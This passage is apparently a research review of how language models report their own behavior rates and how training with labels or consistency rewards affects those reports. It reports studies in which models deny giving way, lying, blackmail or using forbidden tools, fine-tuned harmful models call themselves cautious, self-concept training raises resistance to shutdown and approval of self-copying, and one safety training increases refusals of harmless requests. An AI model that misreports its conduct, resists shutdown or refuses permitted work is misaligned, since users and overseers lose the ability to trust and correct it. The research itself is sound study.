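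Random errors should partly cancel over many labels, depending on how the model is trained. Suppose a developer has many families of prompts, all with a true rate of 30%, and takes only five samples from each. About 17% of the labels will be 0%, 36% will be 20%, 31% will be 40%, and the rest will be higher. The ordinary fine-tuning loss treats each number as text, so the model learns to give each answer about as often as it appeared. Its most likely answer is then 20%, which is too low.

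Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For questions about rates, the score was 1 minus the squared difference between the stated rate, q, and the measured one. Claude Opus 4.7's answer of 92% in the programming example, where the measured rate was 20%, scored 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. Measuring the rate from n samples makes the expected penalty

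(q − p)² + p(1 − p) / n

As with the Brier score, the second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the best answer is the true rate, even with five samples. The noise still slows learning, because a good answer can score badly by chance.

Zeng and colleagues drew their training questions from about 100 public datasets and excluded the four they used for testing. They scored the models against a baseline that uses only the model's overall behavior and, for questions about rates, always gives its average. Without this comparison, a model could look accurate just by learning that a behavior is rare. Training improved the average score in three families of open models, with some gains on kinds of question not used in training. The average covers several kinds of question, including whether an edit to the prompt would change the answer, so it doesn't show how much the models learned about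 rates in particular.

### Three kinds of label

Blandfort and Pawar compared labels more directly by fine-tuning several large open models, each on records of its own behavior. They used a public collection of yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, separate from the nine tests they had used to measure self-reports without fine-tuning. After grouping the questions in each category by topic with software, they measured how often each model answered yes in each group.

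The simplest label was the rate itself. The training prompt contained several questions from one category, followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The target answer was the measured number, such as 83. The prompt never named the category, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

Another version used the same example questions, but the task was to predict how many more or fewer times the model would say yes than a typical language model. If the model said yes to 43 questions in 100 and the other models averaged 60, the label was −17. Rates of saying yes are strongly correlated across models, so a model can predict the plain rate well by knowing how assistants usually answer, but that knowledge doesn't help it predict the difference. The difference is less useful to a user, though, who would need to know the typical rate to interpret it, and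 it changes whenever the developer compares the model with a different set of models.

The researchers also built 30,000 examples modeled on those of Binder and colleagues. Each contained one prompt and a question about a property of the model's own response to it, such as the second word. The researchers ran the model on the prompt to get the label. Each label describes a single response and doesn't measure how often any behavior occurs.

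### What four models learned about themselves

For the main test, Blandfort and Pawar chose a tendency that they call the acquiescence gap. Each category of questions is about one behavior or opinion. For some questions "yes" expresses it, and for others "no" does. A category about liking risk might ask both "Do you enjoy taking risks?" and "Do you prefer to play it safe?" The gap is how much more often the model expresses the behavior when "yes" is the answer that expresses it. If Y is the share of yes answers to the first kind of question and N the share to the second, then

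gap = Y − (1 − N) = Y + N − 1

A model that says yes to 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second has a gap of 0, because it appears to like risk equally under both wordings. A model that says yes to everything has a gap of 1. The gap is exactly twice the yes-bias that Meyer and colleagues measured in personality questionnaires, if yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

The gap is a good test of self-knowledge because, unlike the raw rates, it is barely correlated across models. General knowledge of assistants should therefore be little help in predicting it. The table shows the correlation between each model's predicted and measured gaps over 40 categories held out from training.

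| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 |

Noise in the measurements limits even a perfect forecaster to a correlation of about 0.98, so Llama and Gemma came close to the maximum. Qwen's improvement is less certain because its earlier correlation of +0.76, measured over 40 categories, has a 95% interval from about +0.59 to +0.87, which includes its later score.

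Fine-tuning also changed how the models answered the questions. Llama's gap moved by an average of 0.27, and DeepSeek's by 0.04. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured each model again after training. The right-hand column compares each model's predictions with the new measurements.

These are the best results for frequency labels so far, and they show that a model can learn to predict one of its own tendencies on categories it hasn't seen in training. But the tendency only concerns one-word answers to short questions, and the model sees examples of those questions before it predicts. It could partly be answering them internally and counting the answers, which would be impossible for a ten-turn conversation.

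### Little of it carried over

Blandfort and Pawar found no broad improvement in how well the models described their behavior in the nine original tests. Improvement would be expected if the models had learned something general about themselves. After training on plain rates, the average correlation between self-reports and behavior rose from +0.06 to +0.08 for Llama, from +0.03 to +0.07 for Gemma and from +0.02 to +0.06 for DeepSeek, and stayed at zero for Qwen.

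The results for giving way on exam questions were inconsistent. DeepSeek's correlation rose from +0.06 to +0.29, but Gemma's fell from −0.11 to −0.34 and Llama's from 0.00 to −0.24. A negative correlation means that a model predicts more giving way in the subjects where it gives way less. Training Llama on deviations instead of plain rates raised its correlation from 0.00 to +0.33. A developer couldn't count on either kind of label to improve a model's predictions about how it responds to pushback.

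Self-reports of demographic bias improved in all four models after training on plain rates, by between 0.04 and 0.41. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of three of the four models' behavior, which means that fine-tuning had made those three more typical. Blandfort and Pawar subtracted this change to estimate how much each model had learned about itself in particular. The adjusted gain was 0.29 for Gemma and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the others.

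Even these small gains need some discounting. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.04, and most of its estimated gain comes from the other models' behavior becoming a worse predictor. The fuller results omit Llama and Qwen on this test because their measured rates were too noisy to score. Gemma is therefore the only clear success. Training on deviations increased Gemma's gain to 0.40 but gave DeepSeek none, so asking for the model-specific part didn't reliably teach it.

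Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training helps when three conditions hold. Models must differ on the behavior, or the model has nothing specific to itself to learn. Safety training must not have taught the model to deny the behavior when asked about itself. The behavior must also be simple enough to show up in a single response. They present this as a hypothesis because nine tests are too few to separate the conditions. The tests about harmful behavior also tended to be long, so a failure on them could be due to denial or length.

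### One response and many

Training on labels about single responses produced much larger gains on the task those labels covered. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a property of its response in categories left out of training, and how well its self-reported rates matched its behavior on the other tests. Always guessing the most common property would have been right 38% to 43% of the time.

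| Model | Single responses predicted correctly | Self-reported rates, correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Llama became much better at predicting its next response but no better at describing how it tends to behave. Showing the models the exact test questions didn't change this. Llama's correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.50, Qwen's stayed about the same, and the other two models got worse.

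This is a problem for a developer who hopes that reports on single responses will add up to knowledge of general tendencies. It also shows that the training could teach a model something, so the lack of progress on rates is probably not just due to too few examples. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training at one level of generality improves reports only at that level.

They offer a hypothesis to explain this. A forward pass is one run of the network, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its forward passes must contain information about the answer, or it couldn't produce it. Fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the words of a self-report. How often a model does something across many situations also depends on its weights, but no single forward pass has to contain that number, so they expect fine-tuning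 to teach the model only to recite it.

The shopping experiments probably don't contradict this, although a weight on ceiling height affects many choices and models that learned to report some shoppers' weights became better at reporting others'. A model choosing a condo for Macbeth has to use something like that weight every time, so the information should be present in each forward pass. But a model can give way to a user about virology without using any figure for how often it does so. If this is right, models may learn to report what goes into their decisions more easily than how those decisions turn out on average.

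Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests of their explanation:

- Show a model all the questions in a group and ask for one overall rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. The information is the same, so if the difficulty lies in combining it, the average should be more accurate.
- Have the model write out its answer to a question before predicting its rate. An improvement would mean that the model can simulate its own behavior but doesn't do so unprompted.
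- Test models trained on rates with questions about single responses, and the reverse. The hypothesis predicts almost no transfer in either direction, and the table above already supports half of this.
- Train a simple classifier to read the model's rates from its internal activity while it answers. Success would suggest that the information is present but doesn't reach the self-report.

### Summaries that depend on sampling

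A model's distribution over answers to a single question is broader than one response but narrower than a general tendency. For example, a model might give a different date each time someone asks it when a Colombian town was founded. A full self-report would list the likely dates and say how likely each one is. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in May 2025) tested whether models can write such a summary.

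The researchers needed a way to compare a written summary with the distribution of a model's answers. They sample a new answer from the model, hide one word of it, and have a second language model guess the missing word, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses should have the same probabilities. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. When the researchers compared complete summaries with accurate ones that left out some possibilities or details, the complete version scored better in 93% of pairs.

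The table gives results for four of the models, averaged over 3,000 factual questions and multiplied by 1,000. The first column is the score for the model's most likely answer, with no mention of alternatives.

| Model | Most likely answer | Summary written directly | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
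| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |

When a model directly summarized what it might say, the summary was usually no better than a single answer, and reasoning first generally made it worse. The models wrote good summaries only after the researchers sampled their answers and put those samples in the prompt. With the samples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 on one set of questions, while people who summarized samples of its answers scored 90.

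The direct summaries failed because they listed plausible alternatives instead of the answers the model actually gives. For the Colombian town of Valdivia, ten samples from Qwen2.5 72B gave ten different dates. Its summary offered two dates in 1679, neither of which was among the ten. The model also hedged when its samples agreed. All ten put the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition in 1988, but the summary said it might have been 1986. Over all the questions, the summary mentioned alternatives in about two thirds of the cases where the model's answers agreed and in 85% of the cases where they didn't. The mention of alternatives is therefore only a weak signal of whether the model would give the same answer again.

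Kirchhof and colleagues then tried to train the skill directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries that a model had written after sampling, so that it would write such summaries without sampling. After 20 passes through examples from one collection of questions, the score (lower is better) improved from 93 to 87 on the training questions but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same collection. On a different collection, it worsened from 95 to 98. Direct preference optimization, which made the good summaries more likely relative to single answers, didn't produce a consistent improvement either. The model had apparently memorized particular summaries and their style.

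This experiment used one small model and a modest number of examples, so a larger effort might do better. The acquiescence gap differs in that a tendency to say yes probably varies smoothly from one category of question to the next, so a model can extend what it has learned to a new category. Knowing how its answers vary on one trivia question doesn't help it predict how they vary on another. The result also qualifies Blandfort and Pawar's explanation, because the distribution belongs to a single prompt but training still didn't get the model to report it. However, a full answer takes many forward passes, and the first may contain little information about the dates or names that come later.

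The method that worked is also the simplest for a developer. Software could run the assistant several times on the user's question and have it summarize the results. This would take more computation than a direct answer, and with ten or twenty samples, any stated rate would have a large error. But it describes the current model in the current context, without relying on labels that can go out of date.

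### Describing a distribution without following it

Models are often better at describing a distribution than at producing one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. In 200 separate requests, it chose A every time. When they asked it to state the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

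The error measure was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move from some outcomes to others for two distributions to match. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1. The average error over five tasks was 0.03 when GPT-4o described the distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt, when it had to follow it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or naming the bias in the prompt hardly helped.

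Software can't fix the problem by raising the temperature either. On some tasks, GPT-4o favored one answer by a log-odds of 14 or more. Reducing that to a 70/30 split, a log-odds of about 0.85, would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

Fine-tuning seems largely responsible for this error. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers have released the intermediate versions, the error rose from 0.24 for the pretrained model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues point out that rewarding answers individually makes it optimal to repeat the best one. The pretrained models weren't good at following distributions either.

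Opinion surveys are a fairer test of description than prompts that state the percentages, since reading those back is not very demanding. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had answered had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and the results were counted. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for most general-purpose models, but the reverse for models built to imitate human behavior. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people's responses and last at describing them.

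A model's self-reports can be wrong because it can know what distribution of behavior a situation calls for without behaving that way. If an operator tells an assistant to recommend a rival product in 30% of conversations, the assistant may say that it does so 30% of the time even if it never does. Only a count of its recommendations would give the right training label.

A developer who wants that count to reflect what users will experience should collect it across separate conversations. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to write "1" with a set probability. On the first choice, the models jumped almost directly from nearly never writing "1" to nearly always writing it as the requested probability rose. When they made several choices in one response, they seemed to compensate for their earlier ones, and the total number of 1s varied less than it would if the choices were independent. Ten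 answers from one conversation can therefore look well balanced even if ten separate users would all get the same answer.

### Changing the behavior to fit the description

A developer can also train a model to behave at the rate it states, instead of teaching it to report its actual rate. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on requests for a random number from a named mathematical distribution. They trained on 24 kinds of distribution and tested on 12 others. The typical model's error on the new kinds fell to between a quarter and a half of its original level. The training also made the models' answers more varied on requests for a random city or animal, which the training data didn't cover.

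Baldelli and colleagues compared training a model on the exact probability of each possible next token with training it on one sampled token at a time. With the same number of training updates, the results were statistically indistinguishable, although the researchers normally used about ten times as many updates when training on sampled tokens.

The same approach might work for frequency labels. A developer could skip the counting and train on individual outcomes, with the label "yes" if the model gave way in a particular conversation and "no" if it didn't. Training would average over these labels, so the model's probability of saying "yes" should approach its rate of giving way. But a user who asks once would see only a "yes" or a "no". To tell the user the rate, the software would have to read the probability directly or ask the question many times.

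Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning to do the same job. They faced the difficulty that a distribution is a property of many responses, while training needs a reward for each one. Giving every response in a group the same score doesn't work with their training method, which subtracts the group's average and would leave every reward at zero. They instead reward each response according to how rare its outcome is among the others:

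reward = 2 × (target probability − share of the other responses with the same outcome)

Suppose the target is 30% yes and six of a group of ten responses are yes. For each yes, five of the other nine are also yes, so the reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.56), or about −0.51. For each no, three of the other nine are also no, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.33), or about +0.73. Training therefore makes "yes" less likely. Arabi and colleagues leave each response out of its own count because including it would push the model toward fewer distinct outcomes.

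They tested the method on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. When told to flip a coin that comes up heads 0.5% of the time, the original model gave heads a probability of 68%. Training reduced this to 4%, which is still eight times the requested rate. On kinds of distribution not in the training data, the typical error after training was still 0.38 above that of a perfect sampler.

Both methods change how the whole model behaves, which can have side effects. Some of the models that Baldelli and colleagues trained got worse at arithmetic reasoning. Arabi and colleagues found that supervised training on exact probabilities damaged their model's general abilities, while their own method largely preserved them.

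These methods also need someone to choose the target distribution. A developer would not aim for an assistant that flatters 30% of its users, so for most faults it makes sense to reduce the rate and report whatever remains. Calibrated sampling is more useful when an operator asks for variety, such as a game character who accepts a bribe half the time. A model that can follow that instruction could truthfully tell a player that it takes the money about half the time.

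## What happens when one stable self-image is rewarded

Measuring a model's behavior in every context takes many conversations, and the measurements go out of date when the model changes. A developer might prefer to decide once what the model is like and reward it for giving that description in every context. The model would seem consistent, but the reward wouldn't depend on how it behaves in the context where the user is asking.

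The three-context model from the discussion of conditional reports shows the problem. It gives way in 10% of ordinary chats, 40% of conversations with users who claim to be experts, and 90% of conversations where it plays an agreeable companion. These contexts make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its conversations, so its overall rate is 35%.

### Rewarding a fixed answer

Suppose the developer rounds 35% down to the label "does not give way". During reinforcement learning, the developer asks the model in each context whether it gives way under pushback, and a grader gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always denies giving way gets the full reward, even as the companion. If it truthfully answers "yes" as the companion and "no" elsewhere, it gets no reward for the "yes", the answer the companion's user most needs to hear.

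Let a be the probability that the companion admits to giving way. Its expected reward is 1 − a, so training pushes a toward zero. If the grader instead compared the answer with what the model did in a sampled companion conversation, an admission would be right 90% of the time and a denial 10% of the time. The expected reward would be

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

which grows with a, so training would teach the companion to admit it.

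More precise labels don't solve this. If the label were 35% in every context, a squared-error grader would penalize a companion's correct answer of 90% by 0.55², or about 0.30, and would not penalize an answer of 35%.

### Rewarding agreement across contexts

A developer without a label could reward the model for agreeing with itself. The software draws two conversations at random, asks the same question in each, and pays 1 if the answers match. A constant answer always earns 1. If the model says "yes" only as the companion, both answers are "yes" with probability 0.2² = 0.04 and both are "no" with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so it earns 0.68. In general, if a share s of the answers is "yes", the expected reward is

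s² + (1 − s)² = 1 − 2s(1 − s)

This is highest when s is 0 or 1, and lowest when the answers are evenly split.

| What the model says | Fixed label, "no" | Agreement across contexts | Checked against sampled behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| "Yes" only as the companion | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| "Yes" everywhere | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The agreement reward pushes the model toward whichever answer is already more common. A "yes" from the companion matches a second answer only 20% of the time, while a "no" would match 80%, so the companion learns to deny that it gives way. For the company where companions make up 90% of conversations, the same reward would teach the model to say that it gives way even in ordinary chat.

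Rewarding agreement across contexts is legitimate when the question names the context, as in "Do you give way when you speak as a companion?" The true answer is the same wherever someone asks the question, so a model whose answer changes has a fault worth correcting. But a model that always falsely answers "no" also earns the full reward, so training needs another way to make the answer true.

Rewarding agreement between what a model says and what it does is safer. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to state a rule for handling some category of request, separately sampled its response to such a request, and rewarded it when the two fit. In the simplest version, the models often ended up reporting that they followed the rule "be safe" in all situations. This may be true by the model's own idea of safety, but it doesn't help anyone predict a response. The researchers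 had to require rules that state what the model will and won't write and under what conditions, and to penalize needless refusals.

The choice of test conversations matters too. Qwen3 8B seldom refused anything in the training data, so a vague rule about refusing scored as well as an exact one. A developer who checked self-reports about pushback only in ordinary chat, where the model rarely gives in, would also be unable to tell vague reports from exact ones.

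The method worked well when software could check the model's claim exactly. Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then rewarded it for stating biases that made its own flips probable. For the 40 coins used in the reward stage, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from −0.23, which is worse than always stating the average, to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect fit. For ten coins left out of that stage, it was 0.64, about the same as for a model that had been given the true biases of the other 90. Stating the same bias for every coin would have scored badly, because it would have made most coins' flips improbable.

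### The self-image that models already have

Current models tend to describe themselves favorably even without any obvious reward for doing so. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' answers about themselves with their answers about "capable AI agents in general". On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for other agents (95% interval 11 to 19). When the models could see the exact test items, the difference was 9 points.

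The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for questions with only a description of the situation. A negative number means the models predicted too low a rate.

| Test | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy for a customer | −12 | −5 |
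| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 |

The models predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general. A high rate looks good on this measure, so they were not simply choosing smaller numbers whenever the question was about them.

A flattering answer can be more accurate than an unflattering one. In the test about picking a wrong answer for points, the models' answers about themselves were nearly right on average, while their answers about other agents were far too high. Over all nine tests, asking about agents in general removed most of the bias toward low rates but did not make the answers more accurate. The typical error was 27 points for those questions and 25 for questions about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar added this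 comparison after seeing their results, so it is less secure than the claims they fixed in advance.

Some models deny the behavior. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every exam subject. In the one case for which Blandfort and Pawar show both answers, it also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant, so its denial may partly reflect what it predicts for assistants in general. On the forbidden-tool test, every model denied that it would use the tool.

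Clearer questions made the denials stronger. When the prompt explicitly described the behavior as picking a wrong answer to get more points, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

The models could be hiding something they know, so Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave a model a list of behaviors and asked only how many of them it would do, so it never had to admit to a particular one. Comparing the counts with and without the sensitive item gives the implied rate of that behavior. These implied rates did not correlate with behavior. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time produced informative answers from one model on one test. Most of the models seem to have had no better answer to give, though the experiments can't rule out concealment.

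The denials also make it riskier to reward a model for describing itself the same way in every context. If the model already denies a fault in most contexts, the reward will remove the few admissions it makes.

Models' descriptions of their personality can be wrong in a similar way. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into claims about the advice a model gives, and then into about 2,300 dilemmas with two possible actions. They told 25 models to recommend one action, sampled 20 answers to each dilemma, and had another model match each answer to an action. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a 7-point scale of impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

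This comparison covers only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so people chose the impulsive action between 30% and 70% of the time. A model that recommends it 55% of the time may not be rash by human standards. The models were also advising users, not acting themselves. More telling, the self-ratings often failed to show which models were more impulsive than others. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. The models' advice on a given dilemma was therefore stable, so a description that named the kind of dilemma might have been accurate.

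### Harmful models that call themselves safe

A model's self-image can stay the same even when its behavior changes a lot. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six narrow sets of bad examples: insecure code, and bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They then asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and another model scored the answers for harm. In a separate test, each model read descriptions of a cautious AI system and an openly harmful one, and chose which one it more closely resembled.

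All six models became harmful well beyond their training topics. The models trained on finance, medicine and sports gave at least one harmful answer in ten on 87–93% of the questions, compared with 65% for insecure code, 97% for security and 92% for law. The finance, medicine and sports models nearly always chose the harmful description, while the other three always chose the cautious one. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker split.

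| Fine-tuned on | Qwen chose the harmful description | Llama chose the harmful description | Llama claimed its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |

For the last column, Weckauff and colleagues showed a model one of its own harmful answers beside a harmless alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. On Qwen, the finance model chose its own harmful answer 99% of the time and the insecure-code model 14%. When its own answer was the harmless one, the insecure-code model chose it 97% of the time.

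The cautious self-descriptions may be less false than they look. A question counts toward the first set of figures if any of ten answers was harmful, so a model that answered harmfully 20% of the time would score about 89%. Such a model could fairly say it is more like the cautious system and its harmful answer was the less likely one. But models with similar rates of harm gave opposite descriptions of themselves, so at least some of the descriptions must be wrong.

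The cautious models' self-image had shifted somewhat. When asked to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The forced choice between two descriptions did not reveal this shift. In a preliminary analysis, the pattern of internal activity associated with harmful answers was almost unrelated to the pattern associated with a model rating itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which features of the training data determined whether the self-image changed.

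These results are some evidence against the theory that one character produces both a model's behavior and its description of that behavior. They also show that a developer who rewards a fixed self-image could lose useful warnings. Three of the models gave such a warning when asked about themselves, and rewarding each one for calling itself a cautious assistant would have trained it to stop.

### When the grader is also a model

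Developers often use one model to grade another because human ratings are slow and expensive. If both models have learned the same idea of a good assistant, the grader may accept the other model's self-description because it fits that idea.

Contreras's questionnaire study offers some evidence of this. On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions matched AI judges' ratings much better than they matched people's ratings, although the people and the judges agreed fairly well with each other (a correlation of .59). If one shared quality explained all three measures, self-descriptions and people's ratings should have correlated at about .3 or more, but they correlated at .18.

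The shortfall could still be chance, and the judges' ratings had no clear link with self-descriptions on the other four traits. But judges favoring their own company's models can't explain the result, because no judge rated those models. The link between self-descriptions and judges' ratings also remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the answers. Checking that several judges agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because they may all share the bias. Contreras recommends checking judges of abstract qualities against people's judgments.

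*Self-CTRL* has a more concrete example of a grader that was too easily satisfied, in which the trained model itself played jurors with different ethical theories. One user asked the model to look for signs of poor "cultural fit" in university applications, for example from minority candidates. The original model offered to help, although its stated rule excluded discriminatory content, and the jury scored the match at 0. After training that adjusted only the rules, the model still offered to help, but its rule now excluded things like instructions for suicide and explosives. The new rule didn't conflict with the response because it didn't cover the request, and the jury gave the match full marks.

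On the whole, training the rules made them more informative. Pres and colleagues had Gemini use each rule to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterward. A developer should therefore probably judge self-reports by whether someone else can predict the model's behavior from them. For a tendency such as giving way, the judge could mark each response separately and software could count the results, so the judge would never have to decide whether a general description sounds right.

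### Whether the behavior follows the description

Defenders of a stable self-image can reply that a self-description is a commitment, and that training a model to say "I hold firm" may make it hold firm. The statement would then be false at first and become true later.

The best recent evidence for such an effect comes from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026). Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models to say that "I" refers to one thing: the model's weights, the running conversation, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but not what it wanted. They then described a maintainer's plan to end one of these things and asked the model whether to approve it.

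Each version became more likely to reject the plan that would end whatever it had learned to identify with. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for the goal to 52 for the running conversation. In 14 of the 20 other combinations, models became more willing to accept the change, so the training didn't make them resist change in general. The training also affected behavior that the data didn't cover. The original models approved 15% of proposals to copy themselves for no practical benefit, while the versions that identified with something copyable, such as the weights or the goal, approved 42–53%.

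This shows that a self-description can change choices that the training never mentioned, which the defenders' argument requires. But the choices were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, using supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward. The unplanned preference for copying is also a reason for developers to be careful about which self-image they install.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found a similar but less consistent effect. The models learned beliefs while playing an ordinary person talking to a counselor, and kept them when given a standard assistant prompt. The beliefs changed some behavior on unrelated tasks, but one measure moved in the wrong direction. Conformity, probably the measure most similar to giving in, didn't change.

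Weckauff and colleagues also found that a little training on self-description could reduce harm. They further fine-tuned the finance, medicine and sports models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and the share of harmful answers fell. Examples denying consciousness reduced it by a similar amount, but a third set, about self-awareness, didn't have the same effect. One possible explanation for the reductions is that talking about being an AI reinforced the ordinary assistant character.

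Self-CTRL can also train a model's behavior to match its stated rules, which is a more direct way to keep a commitment. This cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The rules didn't become a better guide to the model, and Gemini predicted the model's refusals less accurately with them than without them. Because the method rewards the behavior itself, these results don't show that rewarding the description alone would be enough.

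The strongest evidence against the defense comes from experiments that changed models' internal activity. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added fixed patterns to the activity of four small models while the models filled in questionnaires or played games involving risk. Patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking or related personality traits changed the self-ratings in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the play in none of 40 combinations. Patterns built from the models' own choices in the games changed the play in all 16 combinations but had little effect on the self-ratings. When the researchers combined the two kinds of pattern in opposite directions, the models usually described themselves as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

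Training differs from this kind of steering and might connect the self-description to the behavior. But persona prompts, which also made self-reports more stable, didn't make behavior match them either. The results that favor the defense mostly involve choices described in text, often about the model's own future, where the learned self-description is clearly relevant. That self-description may not affect how a companion model responds to an upset, insistent user at all.

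Even a substantial effect might not be enough. If training the model to say "I don't give way" halved its rate of giving way in every context, the companion would still give way in 45% of its conversations while denying it. The developer couldn't learn this by asking the model, because it would give the same denial whether the rate had fallen to zero or hadn't changed.

### An experiment that would settle it

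No published experiment seems to have rewarded a model for giving the same self-description under different personas and then measured its behavior under each one. The risk that such training produces a confident but false self-image is therefore an inference from how the rewards work and from these related results.

A developer could test this by counting how often a model gives way in, say, ten contexts, including personas and insistent users. The developer would then reward one copy of the model for denying that it gives way, whatever the context, and another for reporting the rate measured in each context. A third copy would get the same amount of training on something unrelated. The developer would count again in the original contexts and in some new ones. With 400 conversations per context for each copy, the standard error of a difference between two copies would be at most 3.5 percentage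 points, so a drop of 10 points would be fairly clear.

If the copy trained to deny the fault gave way much less often than the third copy, the defenders would be right that the description changes the behavior. If the two gave way equally often, the reward would only have taught the model to make a false statement. Learning to deny one fault may also lead a model to deny others, so the developer should check whether the copy trained to deny had begun to deny faults that the training never mentioned.
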